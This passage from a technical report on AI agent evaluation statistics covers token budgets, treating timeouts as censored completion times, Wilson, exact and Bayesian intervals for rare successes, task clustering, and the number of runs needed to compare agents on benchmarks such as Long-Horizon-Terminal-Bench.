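### Larger token budgets on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget more widely. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier AISI results from two sets of cyber tasks. Each model made ten runs per task on the five main benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. Agents could revise and resubmit their answers. In half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they received only confirmation that it had been saved.

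The gains over the budgets that evaluators usually allow differed greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
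| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, as having little headroom beyond their usual budgets. For Terminal-Bench, this is mostly because they raised the budget only 37% above the top of the usual range, compared with 78-fold on Humanity's Last Exam. Relative to the size of the increase, scores on Terminal-Bench rose nearly as much as on FrontierMath. Both estimates are rough, because the Terminal-Bench figure extrapolates from a small increase and the FrontierMath set has only 12 tasks.

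They also tested whether the curves were still rising at the largest budget. For a score $y$ at the cap, they calculated

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

which is the gain from the last doubling, expressed as points per tenfold increase. They counted a curve as still growing if $g_{\text{cap}}$ was at least one point. All six models passed this test on Terminal-Bench, and all ten passed it on the larger set of cyber tasks. The bar is low, however. One point per tenfold increase is 0.3 points per doubling, and on Terminal-Bench each model made 430 runs with feedback and 430 without. Two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to put a curve above the threshold.

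A flat curve can also have opposite causes. On The Last Ones, the simulated network described earlier, the oldest and newest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, both levelled off within 100 million tokens. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32 steps.

On Terminal-Bench, 65.8% of runs in which agents received feedback ended with a correct answer, and 13.2% ran out of tokens. In the other 21.0%, the software stopped the agent because a second model judged that it had submitted the same answer at least three times in a row. A larger token budget could therefore add at most 13.2 percentage points under the same rules. On FrontierMath, only 5.0% of runs with feedback ran out of tokens. The rule against repeated answers saves money, but because of it nobody knows whether the stopped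 agents would eventually have tried something else.

An evaluator with a fixed token budget can use it on one long run or several short ones. The researchers compared a single run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent has to build up its work in a computer environment, the rate rose only from 65.7% to 72.0%. Splitting helped there only once the total budget reached between 5 and 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. When most runs time out, then, adding more runs at the same limit is a poor substitute for raising the limit. The comparison also assumes that someone can tell which of the ten runs succeeded.

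Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, and on most benchmarks this was mainly because they solved more tasks and solved them more reliably. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only some benchmarks. A tight limit can therefore make a new model's improvement over its predecessor look smaller than it is.

### Longer tasks with no timeout

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026) uses a benchmark called HORIZON that gradually lengthens tasks. It starts with short tasks and either adds steps that no agent can skip or joins several tasks into one. In one joined web task, the agent has to report what customers think of a brush and how much the latest cancelled and latest pending orders cost. The experiments tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web tasks, operating-system tasks, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms, with three runs at each length.

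The robot results show the steepest published decline. The agent learns where three coloured cubes are and writes a plan from four kinds of action, such as moving or closing a gripper. The simulator carries out the plan, and a person judges the result. As the tasks got longer, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.926 to 0.407, 0.259 and 0.074, and Claude's fell from 0.963 to 0.259, 0.111 and 0.037.

A step or time limit is unlikely to explain this, because the agent writes its whole plan before the robot moves. Accumulated errors don't explain it well either. If each part of a longer task succeeded independently with probability 0.926, it would take about 34 parts to bring the success rate down to 0.074, but these tasks involve only three cubes. Combining the parts made each of them harder, perhaps because the agent had to work out the order of the moves or where a cube would be after an earlier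 move.

These rates come from a small number of attempts. All eight are multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine tasks in each of three runs. If so, 0.926 is 25 successes out of 27 and 0.074 is two. The decline from 25 to two is far too large to be chance, but the steps in between are uncertain. The rate of 0.259, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.231 across runs, which fits runs that completed zero, three and four of the nine tasks.

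Completion also fell with length in the other three settings. It dropped sharply after very little lengthening for web agents, and declined later for agents working with operating systems and databases. The starting completion rates on the web and operating-system tasks are probably too high, because the developers chose tasks on which GPT-5-mini had a perfect success rate in a baseline run. Some of those successes will have been lucky, so completion would tend to fall on a second run even if the tasks stayed the same length.

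HORIZON shows that a completion rate can fall to a few per cent without any timeouts. When agents fail long tasks under a tight limit, the length of the task may therefore cause some of the failures that seem, from the timeout count, to be due to the limit. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to run tasks of each length under several limits.

### One long run or separate budgets

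The curves of McFadyen and colleagues come from long runs that they examined afterwards. For each run $i$ they recorded the final credited score $s_i$ and the number of tokens $\kappa_i$ at which the agent first reached it. The curve at budget $t$ is then the average over all $N$ runs of the scores reached by that point:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 if the agent reached the goal within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. With this method, one set of 200-step runs gives a result for every limit up to 200, whereas separate runs at 50, 100, 150 and 200 steps could take up to two and a half times as many steps in total.

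But such a curve matches the results of real limits only if agents don't plan around the time they have, as METR warns in its note. An agent with 90 minutes may spend the first ten reading files, whereas under a ten-minute limit it would have written a crude solution immediately. Curves from long runs tend to understate what such agents can do with little time, and so exaggerate the benefit of more time.

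The formula also cannot produce a falling curve, because a run keeps its best score once it has reached it. Real agents sometimes make their own work worse. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or the last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks, and that on HealthBench models often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where the grader inspects the final files, an agent with more time could break a program that worked at minute 60.

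How a run ends can also affect its grade. Qwen models in *Odysseys* often stopped without a final answer, so the developers prompted them for a summary after the run. A 200-step run cut at step 100 has no such summary to grade.

The *Odysseys* scores for Opus 4.6 at 100 and 200 steps may come from the same runs. The model scored 44.5% in the original 100-step experiment, and the curve for the 200-step runs also passes through exactly 44.5% at step 100. Two independent sets of runs on live websites would normally differ by a few points. If the runs are the same, the rise to 76.5% shows how much Opus 4.6 achieved between steps 100 and 200, and the model might have scored differently at step 100 if it had been told about a 100-step limit.

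Evaluators could check whether cutting long runs short gives the same completion rate as setting a lower limit. They would run an agent under a stated limit of 100 steps and compare its completion rate with that of its 200-step runs cut at step 100. If the two rates agree, the curve computed from the longer runs is good enough for that agent and task set.

### Timeouts as censored completion times

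Even a well-made curve stops at the largest budget tested. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, deals with such incomplete data on the time $T$ that an agent needs to complete the task. If a run times out at 90 minutes, $T$ is censored, meaning that the evaluator knows only that it is greater than 90 minutes. If the agent is going in circles, $T$ may be infinite.

The standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. At each time $t_i$ when at least one run finishes, let $d_i$ be the number of runs that finish and $n_i$ the number still going just before. The estimated probability that a run is still unfinished at time $t$ is

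$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

and the estimated completion rate by time $t$ is $1 - \hat{S}(t)$. A censored run counts in $n_i$ until observation stops and then drops out. This suits a run that a technical fault cuts short, such as the interrupted GPT-6 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy network. The evaluator doesn't have to choose between discarding the run and calling it a failure, because it contributes the hours during which it was observed.

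The method assumes that censored runs would have gone on to do as well as the runs that remain. This is reasonable for a random fault but wrong for an early exit, because an agent that has quit will never complete that run. Statisticians call an early exit a competing event because it rules out the event being studied, as death from another cause does in a medical study of relapse.

With competing events, the appropriate estimate is the cumulative incidence. It adds up the share of all runs that finish at each time:

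$$\hat{F}(t) = \sum_{t_i \le t} \hat{G}(t_i^-) \, \frac{d_i}{n_i}$$

Here $\hat{G}(t_i^-)$ is the estimated probability that a run has neither finished nor quit before $t_i$. When a run quits, it lowers $\hat{G}$ at all later times, so it still counts as a run that did not succeed.

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs with a limit of 90 minutes. Twenty agents quit at 30 minutes, six finish at various times after that, and 74 are still working at the limit. If the evaluator treats the 20 that quit as censored, 80 runs remain when the first agent finishes, 79 when the second does, and so on:

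$$\hat{S}(90) = \frac{79}{80} \times \frac{78}{79} \times \dots \times \frac{74}{75} = \frac{74}{80} = 0.925$$

The estimated completion rate is then 7.5%. The cumulative incidence is 6%. Just before the first completion, 80% of runs are still going, and one in 80 of those finishes, which adds one percentage point. Each of the other five completions adds the same amount. The result equals the plain count of six in 100, as it always does when every run has the same limit and nothing else interrupts it. The cumulative incidence is more useful than the plain count when limits differ between runs, when faults cut some runs short, or when the evaluator wants the whole curve.

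The 6% is the observed completion rate. The 7.5% is an estimate of the share of agents that would have finished within 90 minutes if those that quit had kept working and done as well as the others. An evaluator who plans to stop agents from quitting might want that estimate, but the assumption that the quitters would have done as well is hard to defend. Agents may quit because they are stuck, in which case 7.5% is too high, or because they wrongly believe they have nearly finished, in which case it may be too low.

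Wrongly treating early exits as censored can raise the estimated completion rate more when early exits are common. In the July results from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 30 of 690 runs succeeded and 124 were early exits, so this mistake could raise the rate from 4.3% to at most 5.3%. The rate would reach that maximum if every early exit came before the first success. On BABA-Bench, 921 of 1,974 runs reached all the outcomes and agents closed 744 cases early, so the same mistake could raise the rate from 46.7% to as much as 75%.

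Neither estimate covers what happens after the limit. In the example, the 74 agents still working might all finish in the 91st minute, or none of them might ever finish, so the eventual completion rate could be anywhere from 6% to 80%. In the July results from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 518 runs timed out, so without a limit the same agents might have completed anywhere from 4% to 79% of their runs.

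## Statistical theory for one agent with few or no completions

Once the budget is fixed, the uncertainty about a completion rate comes mostly from the small number of runs. The binomial distribution is the simplest model of it. An evaluator makes $n$ runs, each of which completes with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of exactly $s$ completions is

$$P(s) = \binom{n}{s} p^s (1-p)^{n-s}$$

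The model assumes that the evaluator chose $n$ in advance rather than stopping at the first success. It also assumes that no common cause, such as an outage at the model provider, makes several runs fail together. Finally, it assumes that every run has the same chance of success, which is false for 46 different tasks. This matters little when each task gets one run, but a lot when tasks get several.

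### The normal interval and its critics

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that scores on question-and-answer tests of language models usually came without error bars, and recommended the textbook formula. With $\hat p = s/n$, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p (1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed.

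With 46 runs, the interval has a negative lower end for any count from one to three completions, although a completion rate can't be negative. For one completion, it is −2.0% to 6.4%. For no completions, it runs from zero to zero, which would rule out any chance of success after only 46 failures. In the July results from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 14 of the 15 models completed three tasks or fewer, so only GPT-5.5 gets a sensible interval.

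The nominal 95% interval also misses the true rate far too often. An agent with a true rate of 2% has a 39% chance of completing nothing in 46 runs, and the interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate. For this agent, the interval contains the true rate only about 60% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected to using the normal formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true rates, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few were near zero, where the interval does worse. At a true rate of 2%, the same interval from 100 runs contains the true rate about 87% of the time.

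The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller claims only that the formula works for large numbers of questions, and most of his examples have thousands. Bowyer and colleagues accept it at that size, but argue that specialised benchmarks are now too expensive to be so large, that better intervals are just as easy to compute, and that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough. Their case is even stronger when completions are rare, because the normal approximation needs a reasonable number of successes as well as runs.

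The bootstrap, another common method, repeatedly resamples the observed results and measures how much the average varies. It fails when there are no successes, because every resample of 46 failures is also 46 failures, so the average never varies. Bowyer and colleagues found bootstrap intervals unreliable in small evaluations, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached the same conclusion from simulations with 15 to 100 items. For a single success rate, both recommend the Wilson interval, published in 1927.

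Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. This cutoff would exclude the 12 runs that GPT-6.2 Astra made on AISI's Zero Energy network. But valid intervals exist for any number of runs, so reporting a wide interval for a small number of runs is better than reporting none.

### Wilson and exact intervals

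The normal interval collapses at zero because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's interval contains every $p$ for which the observed rate lies within $z = 1.96$ standard errors of $p$, with the standard error calculated at $p$ itself. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z \sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

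With no completions, this runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$.

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $s$ or more completions would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $s$ or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=s}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p_L^k (1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{s} \binom{n}{k} p_U^k (1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

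If $s = 0$, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$.

These are the 95% intervals for three results. The last column uses a Bayesian method explained below.

| Completions | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 27.8% | 0 to 30.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| 0 of 46 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 7.7% | 0 to 7.7% | 0.05% to 7.5% |
| 1 of 46 | −2.0% to 6.4% | 0.4% to 11.3% | 0.06% to 11.5% | 0.5% to 11.3% |

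Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with an agent that succeeds 30% of the time. The same formulas apply when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12 runs, which gives an exact lower confidence limit of 73.5%, so it might fail about a quarter of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. With a true rate of 2% and 46 runs, Wilson's interval contains the true rate 93.6% of the time and the exact interval 98.7%. Wilson's interval can fall somewhat short of its stated coverage, while the exact interval never does under the binomial model. An evaluator who wants to argue that a capability is rare should probably use the exact interval despite its extra width.

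### The rule of three

For a clean sheet, the usual question is how high the rate could be, so an evaluator may put the whole 5% error allowance on the upper side. The upper limit is then the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the rule of three. For 46 failures it gives 6.5%, close to the exact one-sided limit of 6.3%. The 7.7% in the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side. For ten failures the rule gives 30%, above the exact one-sided limit of 25.9%.

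A success rate of 6.3% is still just compatible with 46 failures on one task, and at that rate a hundred further independent runs would almost certainly include a success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) develops bounds for repeated attempts at tasks that evaluators test stage by stage.

The same arithmetic gives the number of runs an evaluator should plan. If the true success rate is 2%, a 95% chance of at least one success requires $1 - 0.98^n \ge 0.95$, or at least 149 independent runs. Forty-six runs give only about a 60% chance. At Li and colleagues' average cost and duration, 149 runs would cost about $1,600 and take nine days if run one after another. Comparing two agents takes many more runs.

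### Bayesian estimates and the choice of prior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the evaluator believes about $p$ before the runs, and combines it with the results to give a posterior distribution. The beta distribution makes this easy. If the prior is $\text{Beta}(a,b)$, the posterior after $s$ completions in $n$ runs is

$$\text{Beta}(a+s,\; b+n-s), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

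Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior, $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With no completions in 46 runs, the posterior mean is 2.1%. With one completion in 46 runs, it is 4.2%, nearly twice the observed rate of 2.2%.

A 95% Bayesian interval contains $p$ with 95% probability, given the prior and the model. Many people mistakenly read an ordinary confidence interval this way. The intervals in the table leave out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, so they exclude a rate of exactly zero even when the agent completes nothing. After 46 failures and no completions, a one-sided interval runs from 0 to 6.2% and includes zero.

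Bayesian intervals had an advantage in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. They also tested mismatched priors and found that the coverage of the Bayesian intervals was generally no lower than that of the normal interval.

The prior matters most when there are few runs. Suppose an evaluator expects the task to be hard and chooses $\text{Beta}(1,49)$, which has a mean of 2%. This prior is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 48 failures. After 46 real failures, it lowers the upper limit of the two-sided interval from 7.5% to 3.8%. After ten, it lowers the limit from 28.5% to 6.1%, so most of the apparent evidence comes from the prior.

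*Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends this approach to graded scores and allows evaluators to reuse earlier evidence "when justified". Using an older model's results to evaluate a new one is risky. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 20 times on Zero Energy, and an evaluator added those failures to a uniform prior for GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the posterior mean of its success rate would be 38%, compared with 93% without the older model's failures.

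### These tasks or tasks like them

A completion rate can describe the tasks in the benchmark or the wider population of tasks they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on a broader population of similar ones.

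An agent's completion rate on a fixed set of tasks can be much less uncertain than the share of all such tasks it can complete. Suppose an agent always completes one particular task out of 46 and always fails the others. Its rate on those tasks is exactly 1 in 46, and repeating the evaluation would give the same result. But the estimate of the share of all such tasks it can complete rests on one success in a sample of 46, which gives an exact interval of 0.06% to 11.5%. With one run per task, the evaluator can't distinguish this agent from one that has a 1 in 46 chance on every task.

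If the tasks are a random sample and each is run once, the binomial model is correct for estimating the completion rate across the population of tasks, even though the tasks differ in difficulty. Each run is a random attempt at a random task, so its chance of success is the population rate. The model overstates the uncertainty about the average completion rate on the sampled tasks themselves, because it includes variation from choosing the tasks.

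However, benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample. Miller describes the population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Li and colleagues tuned the difficulty of their 46 tasks on one model, so it is hard to say what population those tasks represent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also assume random sampling, and warn that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. An interval for the population therefore accounts only for sampling uncertainty, not for any bias in how the developers chose the tasks.

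### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

Running each task several times shows how consistently the agent completes it but adds no new tasks. Let an evaluator run each of $M$ tasks $m$ times. Let $\mu$ be the average success probability in the population and $\tau^2$ the variance of that probability between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu divide the variance of the observed completion rate $\bar p$ into two parts:

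$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{Mm}$$

The term $\tau^2/M$ comes from the choice of tasks, and repeating runs does not reduce it. The other term comes from chance within each task and shrinks as $m$ grows.

An equivalent formula uses the intraclass correlation $\rho = \tau^2 / (\mu(1-\mu))$, which measures how similar runs on the same task are. It is 0 if all tasks have the same success probability and 1 if the agent either always or never completes a task. Then

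$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{Mm} \times \bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a measure from survey sampling of how much clustering increases the variance. Suppose an evaluator runs 46 tasks five times each and $\rho$ is 0.6. The design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.6 = 3.4$, so the 230 runs give as much information about the population as $230/3.4 \approx 68$ independent ones. That is less than 50% more information than running each task once. Even with unlimited repeats, the 46 tasks would give no more information than $46/0.6 \approx 77$ independent runs.

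Between-task variance does not contribute to the standard error when estimating the completion rate on only these 46 tasks, so the 230 runs give the same precision as $230/0.4 = 575$ binomial runs. At a completion rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points for these tasks and 2.7 points for the population of tasks.

Treating every run as a new task can therefore make the standard error far too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points for the population of tasks. Pooling the 400 runs gave a standard error of 2.5 points, which would keep shrinking as runs were added, even with no new tasks.

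The same difference appears when none of 230 runs succeeds. For the 46 tasks themselves, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the average completion rate is 1.3%, the exact limit for 230 runs. It holds even if the tasks differ in difficulty, because for a given average rate, seeing no completions is most likely when every task has the same success probability. For the population of tasks, if nothing is known about $\rho$, the limit is 6.3%, the same as for 46 runs. This is because the agent might always fail some tasks and always complete others, and repeating a failed task would then add no information.

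Tasks can also form clusters, as when a benchmark includes several tasks from one software project or several versions of one problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of clustering with maths problems generated from templates. Scores based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions of each of ten templates.

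Qiu also tested whether pilot data on some questions could predict this increase on others. The simple design effect predicted a 2.77-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the measured increase was 3.52-fold. The simple formula does not account for 100 different templates being a large share of those available, which reduced the variation between samples. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49-fold.

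Clustering can't be estimated reliably from a set with very few clusters. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole clusters. These intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project. Widening ordinary intervals using a correlation estimated from earlier results brought coverage to 93–98% in both sets of experiments. For the software tasks, however, Qiu used only agents with success rates between 10% and 90%, so the result may not hold for agents that complete 2% of their tasks.

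### More tasks or more repeats under a fixed budget

A fixed number of runs estimates the population rate most precisely when each run is on a different task ($m = 1$), because the design effect is then smallest. Some repeated runs are useful for estimating the rate on a fixed set of tasks, because they show whether outcomes on the same task agree.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates a still narrower quantity, the average result of a fixed list of planned runs. In its main example, a model has five recorded answers to each of 880 coding problems, and the evaluator may look at only 1,100 of the 4,400 results. The method checks one answer to every problem and a second answer to 220 randomly chosen problems. If the two results for a problem rarely differ, the unseen results probably resemble the seen ones, so the interval can be narrower.

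This method gave narrower 95% intervals than uniform random sampling of 1,100 answers in 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. With only one answer sampled per problem, the average might be exactly right, but the evaluator would have no direct evidence that the other four answers agreed with the sampled one.

The advantage did not carry over to agents. On sequences of up to two complete agent runs, the method's intervals were narrower than those from uniform sampling in 6 of 144 conditions and wider in the other 138. The method also seems to need many tasks, and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has 46. On constructed data in which all runs of a task agreed and about 10% of tasks had a repeat, its intervals were 31% wider than the baseline's with 128 tasks and 34% narrower with 512.

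The intervals apply only to the planned runs. To cover new runs on the same tasks, Cheng and colleagues add a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\beta)/(2N)}$ on each side, where $N$ is the number of planned runs and $\beta$ is the additional chance of error. For 230 planned runs and $\beta = 0.05$, the margin is 9 percentage points, which is far too wide to estimate a rate of about 2%.

Stopping runs early to fit in more of them doesn't reliably help either. Cheng and colleagues prove that in the worst case, where the deciding event comes at the last step, an unfinished run gives no information about its final outcome. Long tasks that agents complete only near the end of the budget come close to this case.

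### Hierarchical models when nearly every task has zero successes

A hierarchical model estimates how much tasks differ instead of taking $\rho$ as given. Each task has its own success probability $p_i$, drawn from a common distribution, and the model estimates that distribution and the $p_i$ together. The estimate for a task with few runs therefore also uses results from the other tasks.

AISI's *HiBayES* is a framework for fitting such models by Bayesian methods. AISI applied it to GAIA, a benchmark for agents, where many tasks were either always or never solved. A beta-binomial model, which lets success probabilities vary according to a beta distribution, fitted the results better than a binomial model with no such variation. Keller and colleagues use a related type, the generalised linear mixed model. Its simplest form for successes and failures is

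$$\ln \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\beta_0$ sets the typical success rate and $\sigma$ sets how much tasks differ. NIST uses this type of model to estimate generalized accuracy.

Fitting these models requires some successful runs. Suppose an agent completes 5 of 230 runs on 46 tasks. The standard error of the population completion rate, calculated from the spread of the per-task rates, is 2.2 percentage points if all five completions are on one task and 0.9 points if they are on five different tasks. The average rate is 2.2% in both cases, so the total count alone doesn't determine the uncertainty. In the first case, a normal interval based on this standard error again extends below zero. Accounting for the grouping of runs by task corrects the standard error but doesn't make the normal approximation suitable.

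A single completion provides almost no information about $\rho$, and a record with none provides no information about how successes cluster, so the result depends on the assumptions. For 230 runs with no completions, a beta-binomial model gives a one-sided upper limit on the population completion rate of 1.3% if $\rho$ is near 0, 3.3% if it is 0.6, and 6.3% if it is near 1. Applying the rule of three to the 68 effective runs at $\rho = 0.6$ would give 4.4%, which is wrong for this model because the design effect describes the variance of the completion rate, not the probability of observing no completions.

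A Bayesian model still gives an answer because its prior supplies the missing information. For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a prior under which the median of $\rho$ is about 0.59. This may be a sensible default, but the evaluator can't check it against the data when every score is zero. The ordinary formulas fail more visibly. Milletarì and Kundu note that a task with no successes gets an estimated standard error of zero, which doesn't mean that its success probability is zero. Miller's correction for clustered questions is also zero when every score is zero.

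If an agent has no completions, the mixed model has no finite best estimate of $\beta_0$, because lower values always fit at least as well. A prior is needed to keep the estimate finite, and one that looks vague may be quite strong. For example, a normal prior on $\beta_0$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 gives a probability of only about 0.1% to a typical success rate below 1%, compared with 1% under a uniform prior on the rate.

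The published tests of these methods mostly involve agents that succeed much more often. The agents that Milletarì and Kundu analyse completed between 46% and 68% of runs in each business scenario, and both versions of their model failed every attempt on only 35 of 507 tasks. An evaluator could fit several agents together and estimate each task's difficulty from the agents that complete it, but this assumes the same tasks are hard for every agent. When nearly every task has zero successes, showing the upper limit under several values of $\rho$ is safer than relying on one fitted model.

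## Comparing agents when both rarely finish

When two agents each complete only a few per cent of their runs, chance can easily hide a real difference between them or create an apparent one. A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the agents were equally good. By convention, a gap is significant if p is below 0.05. The power of a comparison is the probability that it finds a significant gap when a difference of a given size exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of experiments in language processing, notes that researchers often treat 80% power as the minimum.

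### Power and sample size

Suppose two agents have true completion rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each makes $n$ independent runs. If both rates were equal to their average $\bar p$, the observed difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$. To be significant at the 5% level, it would have to exceed 1.96 of these standard errors. If the true difference is $\delta = p_2 - p_1$, the observed difference varies around $\delta$ with a slightly different standard error, and it passes the threshold 80% of the time if $\delta$ lies 0.84 of these standard errors above it:

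$$\delta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}} + 0.84\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of runs each agent needs:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

In every row of this table, one agent completes twice as many runs as the other. The costs are based on $10.79 per run, the average Li and colleagues report for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

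| True rates | Runs per agent | Cost for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | $50,000 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | $24,600 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | $9,400 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | $4,300 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 | $1,800 |
| 40% and 80% | 23 | $500 |

At low completion rates, the variance of a single run's result is about equal to the rate, so detecting a difference between rates of $p$ and $2p$ with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level takes roughly $(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 3p/p^2 \approx 23.5/p$ runs per agent. Halving both rates doubles the number of runs needed.

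Telling an agent that completes 2% of tasks from one that completes 4% takes 2,280 runs across the two agents, nearly three times the 782 runs in which Li and colleagues tested all 17 of their models. At the average length of 88.9 minutes, the 2,280 runs would take 141 days if done one after another.

Forty-six runs per agent are rarely enough to tell apart two agents that seldom finish. With so few completions, an evaluator would use Fisher's exact test instead of the normal approximation. The test calculates the probability of every possible split of the completions between the two agents. If one agent completes nothing, the other needs at least six completions for a significant result. An agent with a true completion rate of 4% gets six or more in 46 runs less than 1% of the time.

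### The gap at the top of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

In the October results, Grok 4.5 completed 13 of the 46 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 completed seven each. This is the largest gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but it is not statistically significant. An unpaired normal test gives a p-value of about 0.13, and Fisher's exact test gives 0.21.

Both tests treat the two models as if they had worked on different tasks. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses the fact that the tasks are the same. It ignores the tasks that both models completed or both failed, because these don't favour either model. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only Grok 4.5 completed and $c$ the number that only the other model completed. If the models were equally good, each of these $b+c$ tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. For $c < b$, the exact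 two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The totals fix the difference $b-c$ at six, but they don't show how far the two sets of completed tasks overlap:

| Completed only by Grok 4.5 | Completed only by the other model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.26 |

The gap is significant only if Grok 4.5 completed every task that the other model did. A single task that only the other model completed raises the p-value to 0.07.

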